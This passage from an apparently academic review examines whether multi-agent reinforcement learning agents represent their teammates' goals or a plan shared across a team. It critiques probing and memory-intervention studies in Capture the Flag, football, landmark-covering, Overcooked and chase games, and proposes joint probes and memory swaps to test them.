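An agent that plans can still have preferred routes, since a planner that always chose the shortest path would be just as predictable. The agents' response when those routes stopped working is more revealing. Their weights were fixed, so they could not learn from one match to the next, but within a match they could have detected that their flag was repeatedly being taken by another route. The testers' consistent wins suggest that the agents did not adapt enough to stop them. An agent with a good internal model of its opponents should have done better, although one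 that planned only its own path might not have.

Jaderberg and colleagues also examined what the FTW agent retrieved from its external memory. On indoor maps, once it had found the entrances to the two bases, it mostly recalled memories formed at those entrances. This could explain how it settles on routes through an unfamiliar map. The entrances might serve as subgoals, or as landmarks the agent uses to work out where it is. Erasing or swapping those memories during a match would show whether they influence where the agent goes next.

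Some of the agents' success comes from reflexes, which makes winning a poor measure of strategy. They hit 80% of the opponents they tried to tag, while humans hit 48%. When the researchers lowered the agents' accuracy to a human level in games against scripted bots, the agents won less often, but still more often than humans did. Slowing their successful tags to an average of 375 milliseconds made no difference. Something besides fast and accurate tagging must have helped them, but it could have been good movement habits rather than planning.

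### Moving one player in football

The football study tests more directly what influences an agent's choices. Liu and colleagues moved one object at a time and measured how much the agent's action probabilities changed, which they call counterfactual policy divergence. The teammate's influence relative to the ball's grew at least eightfold over training. They also report that the influence of teammates and opponents itself increased, which would mean the ratio did not rise only because the ball mattered less.

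Over the same period, the players stopped crowding around the ball. The researchers measured this as

division of labour = 1 − (time both teammates are within 2 m of the ball) / (time at least one is)

The score fell at first, as both players learned to chase the ball, and later rose above 0.85. By then, when at least one player was near the ball, both were there less than 15% of the time. The other player often headed up the pitch, as if expecting a pass.

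A simple rule could produce both results. If an agent learned to leave the ball alone whenever its teammate was closer, moving the teammate would change the agent's actions, and the two players would spread out. The agent would not need to predict a pass. The divergence shows that the policy responds to the teammate's position, but both this rule and a plan involving the teammate would require that.

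The passing test from the same study is also less decisive than its final score of 60% suggests. A game scored 1 if the player first kicked the ball forwards towards the teammate's side, 0 if it kicked forwards towards the other side, and 0.5 if it kicked backwards or a defender reached the ball first. If every game had included a forward kick, 60% of those kicks would have gone towards the teammate's side. If half the games had scored 0.5, the figure would have been 70%. In both cases, the player had a real but modest preference for the teammate's side, and it could have learned to kick towards a visible teammate without working out what would happen next.

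Liu and colleagues also compared the football policy with four networks trained on separate drills: following a target, dribbling, shooting and kicking to a target. For most of a match, the policy's action probabilities were closest to those of the following network. As a player prepared to kick with its left foot, they moved away from that network, and during the kick they came closer to the other three. Players therefore seem to switch between practised skills as the situation demands. The switch starts before the foot meets the ball, but this doesn't show that the player has planned where the ball will go, because a player that only responds to the ball being close also has to start its run-up before the kick.

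To look for a longer-lasting plan, researchers could change the agent's memory instead of the scene. They would need two moments with nearly the same observation, one after the teammate had been running left and one after it had been running right. Swapping the two hidden states and measuring how the next kick changes would show whether the agent's memory of its teammate affects where it sends the ball.

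## Probes for teammates' goals, and attempts to change them

An agent that could predict its teammates' goals could coordinate with them more easily. Several researchers have looked for such predictions in the networks of agents that play in teams, and a few have tried to change the predictions during play. Their results also bear on whether a team could carry out a plan that no single agent represents in full.

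### Three agents and three landmarks

In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents to cover three landmarks on a flat surface, one agent to each. The team earns more reward when every landmark has an agent nearby and loses reward when agents collide. At each of the 25 steps in an episode, an agent receives 14 numbers giving its own position and velocity, and the positions of the landmarks and the other agents relative to itself.

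The researchers recorded 4,000 episodes and trained a linear classifier for each time step to predict which landmark an agent would be covering at the end. Classifiers given one agent's first hidden layer predicted a teammate's final landmark with 50–70% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. They were less accurate when given the second hidden layer or the raw observation, and the agent's chosen action was no help. Accuracy was above chance from the first step and rose during the episode.

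Matiisen and colleagues conclude that the agents learn to model each other's intentions, but much of the probe's score may have simpler explanations. The network computes its first layer from the observation, so the layer can't contain any information that the observation lacks. Its advantage over the observation comes from putting that information in a different format, as in the football study. An untrained network might provide part of the same gain, but the study didn't test one.

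A probe could also use the agent's own choice to help predict a teammate's landmark. If the layer encodes that this agent will take landmark 1, and the team succeeds, a teammate must end up at landmark 2 or 3, and a guess between those two is right half of the time. A probe could therefore score 50% without any information about the teammate. A score of 70% requires more information, but the teammate's position may be enough, since an agent that is close to a landmark is likely to stay there.

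These networks have no memory, and the observation shows where the teammates are but not how they are moving, so an agent cannot work out their direction. In the notation of the maze example, I(c; h | o, a) is exactly 0, because the observation determines the hidden layer. An agent can still head steadily for one landmark, because the network usually computes the same choice from a slightly different position. But the agent makes that choice afresh at every step and has no stored plan.

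### How a convention can pass for prediction

Matiisen and colleagues got the 50–70% figure by probing agents whose order in the team they had shuffled at random before each training episode. Under the standard training method, each agent developed a favourite landmark, so a classifier could score well by always giving the same answer. Shuffling stopped the agents from relying on fixed assumptions about who would do what.

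The agents trained without shuffling show what can go wrong. Matiisen and colleagues paired each of them with two fixed partners that always went straight to the same landmarks, leaving one free. The table gives the results of one training run, and the others showed a similar pattern.

| Agent | Share of successful episodes in which it covered landmark 1 / 2 / 3 | Success with fixed partners when only landmark 1 / 2 / 3 was free |
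|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 74% / 25% / 1% | 65% / 42% / 3% |
| Agent 2 | 25% / 75% / 0% | 28% / 75% / 2% |
| Agent 3 | 1% / 0% / 99% | 5% / 2% / 78% |

When the three agents played with each other, they covered all the landmarks in 48% of episodes. In 99% of those episodes, agent 3 went to landmark 3. A classifier applied to agent 1's network can therefore predict agent 3's destination in them almost perfectly by always answering "landmark 3", even if nothing in that network concerns agent 3.

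The tests with fixed partners distinguish predicting a teammate from relying on a habit. When only landmark 3 was free, agent 1 just had to notice that its partners had taken the other two, yet the team succeeded in 3% of episodes. Agent 3 did as badly when its preferred landmark was taken. The agents had divided the landmarks among themselves during training, and each network had stored its own part of the division in its weights. This division is a convention, a set of habits that fit together only because the agents learned them together.

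Shuffling made the agents about as successful with fixed partners as with each other, so they must have responded to where their partners were. They could have done so with a rule such as "go to the nearest landmark with nobody beside it", which depends on the partners' positions but doesn't require estimating their goals.

#### Agents that predict each other without looking

In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) built the Prediction Game, a multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) task that rewards only correct predictions. At every step, each of four agents chooses an action and predicts what the other three will choose. An agent sees only what its two neighbours did at the previous step. All four share a reward that grows with the number of correct predictions.

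They trained agents with memory, agents without memory, and "blind" agents that received no observations. They then replaced two members of each trained team with partners that followed fixed cycles of actions.

| Type of agent | Score with the agents it trained with | Score after two are replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Memoryless | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
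| Memoryless, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

A blind agent cannot model anyone, but it can do well if each teammate settles on a predictable action and learns the others' actions. The sighted agents had apparently done much the same, because their scores fell just as sharply when their partners changed.

To check this, Tessera and colleagues measured how much the agents' actions depended on what they saw and remembered. They used the mutual information

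I(X; A) = Σ p(x, a) · log [ p(x, a) / (p(x)·p(a)) ]

where A is the agent's action and X is either its observation or its hidden state. The result is zero when knowing X does not help to predict A. Both values were low for the agents that had learned together.

These measures concern the information the agents use, and a hidden state may contain much more. Mutual information can never exceed the uncertainty about the action, so an agent that always takes the same action scores zero, even if a probe could read its partners' whole history from its memory. A high value for the hidden state is also ambiguous, because the network computes the action from that state.

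### When agents do track their partners

Tessera and colleagues then trained new agents from scratch with two of the cycling partners in the team. These partners do not learn, so the new agents cannot form a convention with them. One partner might play 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 and so on, starting from a random point in each episode. When this partner plays 1, an agent without memory does best by predicting another 1, which is right two times out of three. An agent that counts the repetitions can also predict the switch to 2.

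The recurrent agents learned this task well. The memoryless agents did worse, the blind ones failed to predict the fixed partners, and both mutual information measures rose. These results are good evidence that the recurrent agents remember a partner's past behavior and use it to predict the partner's next action. The same kind of network that had relied on a convention learned to track its partners once the convention no longer worked.

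Agents can often do well in other team games without memory. Tessera and colleagues found that memoryless agents did almost as well as recurrent ones at Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other clues. The memoryless agents did better than the recurrent ones with simulated robots whose body parts have separate controllers. Memory gave a large advantage only in SMAX, a simplified version of StarCraft combat with random starting positions.

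*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) examines the memory of recurrent agents that cook soup with a partner in the game Overcooked. Each partner has one speed for preparing ingredients and another for serving. The agent cannot observe these speeds directly, but it can order its partner to switch between the two jobs. Because partners do not learn and are different in each episode, the agent has to find out what each one is good at.

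Mon-Williams and colleagues trained linear probes to recover a partner's speeds from the average of the agent's hidden states since the start of the episode. The probes did no better than chance at first and improved as the episode went on. They did much worse on agents that had met the same variety of partners but could not give orders. The researchers conclude that agents come to model their partners when they can influence what those partners do.

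Some of this difference may come from the agent's orders. If an agent keeps a quick server on serving duty, the average of its hidden states will reflect a partner that spent most of its time serving, and a probe can use this to predict the partner's speed. An agent that cannot give orders does not create this link between its partner's speed and tasks. The study compares its probes with probes trained on random numbers, which does not address this problem. A probe trained on the averaged observations would show how well the partner's activity alone predicts its speed.

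The agents' behaviour suggests that they keep track of their partners. When the researchers replaced a fast preparer with a fast server halfway through an episode, soup production dropped, then recovered as the agent moved the new partner to serving. The agent might have stored an estimate of how fast the partner was at each task, or followed a cruder rule such as "if little has happened lately, change the partner's job".

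Mon-Williams and colleagues propose starting an agent with the memory it had at the end of an earlier episode with the same partner, to see whether it adapts faster. Starting it with memory from a different partner would be more revealing. If an agent that remembered a quick server began by ordering a slow one to serve, this would show that it holds a belief about its partner's abilities and uses it to choose orders. The result would not by itself show that the agent represents its partner's goal, because in this game the agent sets the partner's task.

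### A belief that did not redirect the agent

The most direct attempt to apply the Sokoban method to two agents is a small experiment in *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* (Cao, 2026). Two agents start at the bottom of a 9-by-7 grid and have to reach separate goals at the top through a left, centre or right corridor. Each knows its own goal but not the other's, and they lose reward if they collide in a corridor. The network is modified from the one in the Sokoban study and has a memory with a place for every square.

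Cao trained linear probes on one agent's memory to predict which corridor its partner would take. The F1 score was 0.344 at the start, which is chance for three corridors, and 0.903 by step five. Cao infers that the agent was tracking its partner's intent.

On such a small grid, five steps may take the partner to or near the entrance of its corridor. A probe that decoded only the partner's current column could then score well. Cao reports no observation baseline, so the result does not show whether the memory contains anything beyond what is already visible on the board. The score could rise because the agent infers its partner's goal from the partner's movements, or only because the partner is getting closer to that goal.

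Both agents share the same weights, which Cao calls a massive confound. The network has to turn a position and a goal into movement for whichever agent it controls. When the partner is near the left corridor, the network may therefore activate features it developed for moving left itself. A probe on these features could appear to detect the partner's intention even if the agent had never learned to infer anything about others.

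#### The failed injection

To test whether the agent used the information, Cao took the probe's weights for one corridor, scaled them to the size of the memory's activity and added them to it during an episode. This should have made the agent treat its partner as heading for that corridor. The agent's action probabilities shifted slightly at that step, but its later behaviour did not change. Only the injection for the right-hand corridor shifted the probabilities more than a random vector did, and that shift was just 1.35 times as large.

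Cao's explanation is that a probe finds the direction in the memory that best predicts the partner's corridor, but the policy may use a different direction. Suppose that two numbers in the memory, m₁ and m₂, both rise when the partner is going left, and that the policy responds only to m₂. If m₁ is less noisy, a probe may put nearly all its weight on it. The probe will then predict the corridor accurately, but adding its weights to the memory will barely change the agent's behavior. Cao also suggests that the real information is spread over many weakly related numbers, and that a choice of corridor is further removed from the network's next calculation than a single move is.

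The injected belief may also have had little behavior to change, because the agent's own goal already determines which corridor it needs. A false belief about its partner should at most make it wait or step aside. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the most useful description of another player's intent depends on the task, and that it is the next move in rock-paper-scissors but the future position in chess. In Cao's corridors, the agent might benefit more from knowing when its partner will enter a corridor than from knowing which one. The agent's memory could also have recovered quickly, because the agent could see its partner again at the next step.

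Swapping memories, as in the test suggested for the football agents, would avoid having to find the right direction. The agent would receive its own memory from another moment when the board looked the same but its partner was heading elsewhere. If its behaviour changed, that would show that the policy uses information about the partner stored somewhere in its memory.

Cao also tried ready-made Overcooked agents, whose memory is a plain list of 64 numbers. Adding the direction for "dish" lowered the team's score by 20 points. The agent may have pursued a dish at the wrong time, or the injection may only have disrupted its play. Because the memory isn't divided by grid square, Cao could not specify which dish or who was holding it.

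### Policies built so that researchers can edit them

Another approach is to design a network in which the probed information has to affect behaviour. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, trained agents with concept bottleneck policies. Such a network first estimates a list of facts that people can understand, such as a teammate's position or whether it is carrying soup. It then chooses its action from these estimates alone. Training rewards good play and also penalises wrong estimates:

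L = L_RL + λ·L_C

where L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss, L_C is the error in the concepts and λ sets its weight. To intervene, a researcher replaces an estimate with another value, such as zero, and measures how much reward the team loses.

In a cooking game with two sets of tools, Grupen found that pairs of agents had learned different ways to work. In one pair, one agent took tomatoes to the pot while the other fetched dishes and delivered the soup. Erasing these agents' estimates about each other made their reward collapse. The agents in another pair worked separately on opposite sides of the kitchen, and the same erasure did not reduce their reward. Grupen could not have identified the coordinating pair from reward alone.

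Grupen erased the estimates one at a time and found that the coordinating pair depended on only one, the direction the teammate was facing. Agents trained without this concept came to depend on whether the teammate had soup. The direction a teammate faces helps predict what it will do next, but dependence on a single signal suggests another convention, which an unfamiliar partner could easily break. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) guards against a similar shortcut. It adds a module that learns to predict the partner's location and future actions, and masks a direct orientation cue so that the module has to use the rest of the observation history.

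Grupen also intervened on agents in a simple grid version of Capture the Flag, at a point in training when the red team had just found a winning strategy. One red agent did worse when it lost its estimates about itself, its home flag and the blue attacker, which fits the role of a defender. The other relied on its estimates about both flags and all the other players, which fits the role of an attacker. Grupen confirmed these roles by watching the agents play. The FTW agents may have similar roles, but nobody has edited their hidden states to find out what information each agent depends on.

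*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes a "strategy" among its concepts for a game of team tag, along with positions and distances. Fixing the estimate for "range" at 0 or 1 changed how often agents tried to tag an opponent. This effect was closer to predictable than the one in Cao's experiment, though tagging an opponent who is in range is a reaction to the current situation rather than a goal or plan.

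These interventions succeed partly because the networks are designed so that the action depends on the concepts, which means erasing a useful concept is bound to affect the action. Most of the concepts are also state features, and Grupen's agents had no memory. They could respond to a teammate's current direction but could not remember an agreement about who would do what.

The cooking pair still completed a recipe with several stages, but they may have done so just by responding to the state of the pot. If one agent brings tomatoes whenever the pot has room and the other brings a dish whenever the soup is ready, they will act in the right order without either agent representing the whole sequence. This could look like a shared plan to a spectator, even though progress is recorded only in the state of the kitchen.

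Agents can also affect each other without coordinating. In Clean Up, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a nearby river. Grupen noticed that the rewards of agents 1 and 2 fell together under interventions, as if they were coordinating. Further analysis traced this to agent 4, which cleaned the river. Agent 1 used estimates of agent 4's direction and the pollution to decide when to go for the new apples. When it lost either estimate, it moved into agent 2's path, and both earned less reward.

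### Shared activity in mice and artificial agents

If a plan were spread over several networks, their activity would have to be related. Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, measured such relations in pairs of mice and pairs of artificial agents. Interacting mice shared about 30% of the variation in the activity of inhibitory neurons in part of the frontal cortex, compared with about 5% for excitatory neurons. The researchers found no significant shared patterns when a barrier separated the mice.

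The artificial agents were an explorer, which earned reward for visiting new tiles, and a chaser, which earned reward for colliding with it. Each had its own recurrent network of 256 units, with no shared weights. If h is the chaser's activity and k is the explorer's, the method looks for directions u and v that maximise

Cov(u·h, v·k)

so that the chaser's activity along u rises and falls with the explorer's along v. It then looks for further pairs of directions at right angles to the earlier ones. The trained pair had many more significant shared directions than agents that had learned only to explore, even when those agents had the same view of each other. From a trained agent's activity, a classifier could also tell whether its partner was approaching or escaping.

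Zhang and colleagues then removed the chaser's ten strongest shared directions just before the network computed its action. If the columns of U are these directions, the calculation is

h′ = h − U·Uᵀ·h

Removing the shared directions made the chaser collide with the explorer less often, keep it in view less of the time and stay further away. Removing a similar amount of randomly chosen activity did not significantly reduce chasing. The shared directions therefore contain something that chasing depends on.

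The shared directions are unlikely to contain a joint plan, because one agent was trying to cause collisions and the other had reason to avoid them. When two players react to each other, their activity becomes correlated even if their goals are opposed. The shared directions may mostly encode the partner's position and behaviour, which a chaser would need even if it only ever turned towards its target. Zhang and colleagues also found shared directions in games with collaborative goals, but the removal experiment on the chaser cannot show whether they serve a different purpose there.

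### Could a team hold a plan that no agent holds?

Two agents could in principle each hold part of a plan. For example, they might operate a crane that has to lower a box at one of four sites, in the north-east, north-west, south-east or south-west. The first agent can move the crane only north and south, and the second only east and west. Before they start, a lamp shows the first agent whether the site is in the north or south, and another shows the second whether it is in the east or west. The lamps then go out. A researcher probes both agents before the crane moves, when their observations no longer reveal the site.

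| What the agents hold | Probe on agent 1 | Probe on agent 2 | Probe on both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate each | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| The whole destination in both agents | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nothing, because they decide on the way | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Guessing is right 25% of the time. In the first case only, the two hidden states together specify a destination that neither specifies alone. In the notation used for the maze, the comparison is between I(c; h₁, h₂ | o₁, o₂), which is 2 bits here, and I(c; h₁ | o₁, o₂) and I(c; h₂ | o₁, o₂), which are 1 bit each. The baseline has to include both agents' observations, because otherwise the probe might do better just by combining what the two agents currently see.

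The joint probe leaves the same ambiguity as a probe on one agent, since the coordinate it reads from each agent may be only a memory of a lamp. Changing these coordinates inside the agents would show whether they guide the crane. If they do, changing "north" to "south" in the first agent should move the box to the south-east site instead of the north-east one, and changing both coordinates should move it to the south-west site.

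Even then, the two agents may have separate plans that happen to fit together. The evidence for a team-level plan would be stronger if each agent adjusted its part to the other's. If a barrier closed the north-east site and left only the south-west one open, both agents would have to change their coordinates. But if both can see the barrier, each may follow its own learned response to it, so the researcher should show it only to the first agent. If the second agent then changes its coordinate after seeing the crane turn south, information has passed between them through the crane's movement. The researcher can then test whether the second agent also responds suitably to turns it never saw in training.

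None of these studies makes this comparison. Matiisen and colleagues predicted each agent's landmark from one network at a time, although they could have tried to predict the whole assignment of agents to landmarks from all three. Zhang and colleagues analysed two networks together, but they looked for correlated activity, so their method could miss a divided plan entirely. In the crane example, the two coordinates are independent, so the halves of the plan need not be correlated.

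Some newer systems deliberately combine the agents' information. In *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026), agents extract concepts from their own histories and pool them into one shared summary, which helps each agent judge its possible actions. The summary could contain a plan that no agent's own memory contains, so it would be a natural place to apply a joint probe and then intervene to see whether all the agents change course together.

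Among the older systems, OpenAI Five is a poor place to look for a plan divided among agents, because its five copies have the same weights and nearly the same input, which is enough to explain their matching forecasts. The FTW agents are more suitable. They have separate weights and views, cannot send messages and trained with changing teammates, so an arrangement between two particular agents could not easily form. A researcher could save both agents' hidden states while they are still in their own base and try to predict which one will attack and which will stay. If the two states together predicted this better than either state alone, and better than both agents' observations, the researcher could then replace one agent's memory with its memory from a similar moment in another match. If both agents then attacked or both defended, that would suggest that each had stored its own role. If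 the other agent changed its role to compensate, the timing would show whether it had first seen its teammate move.
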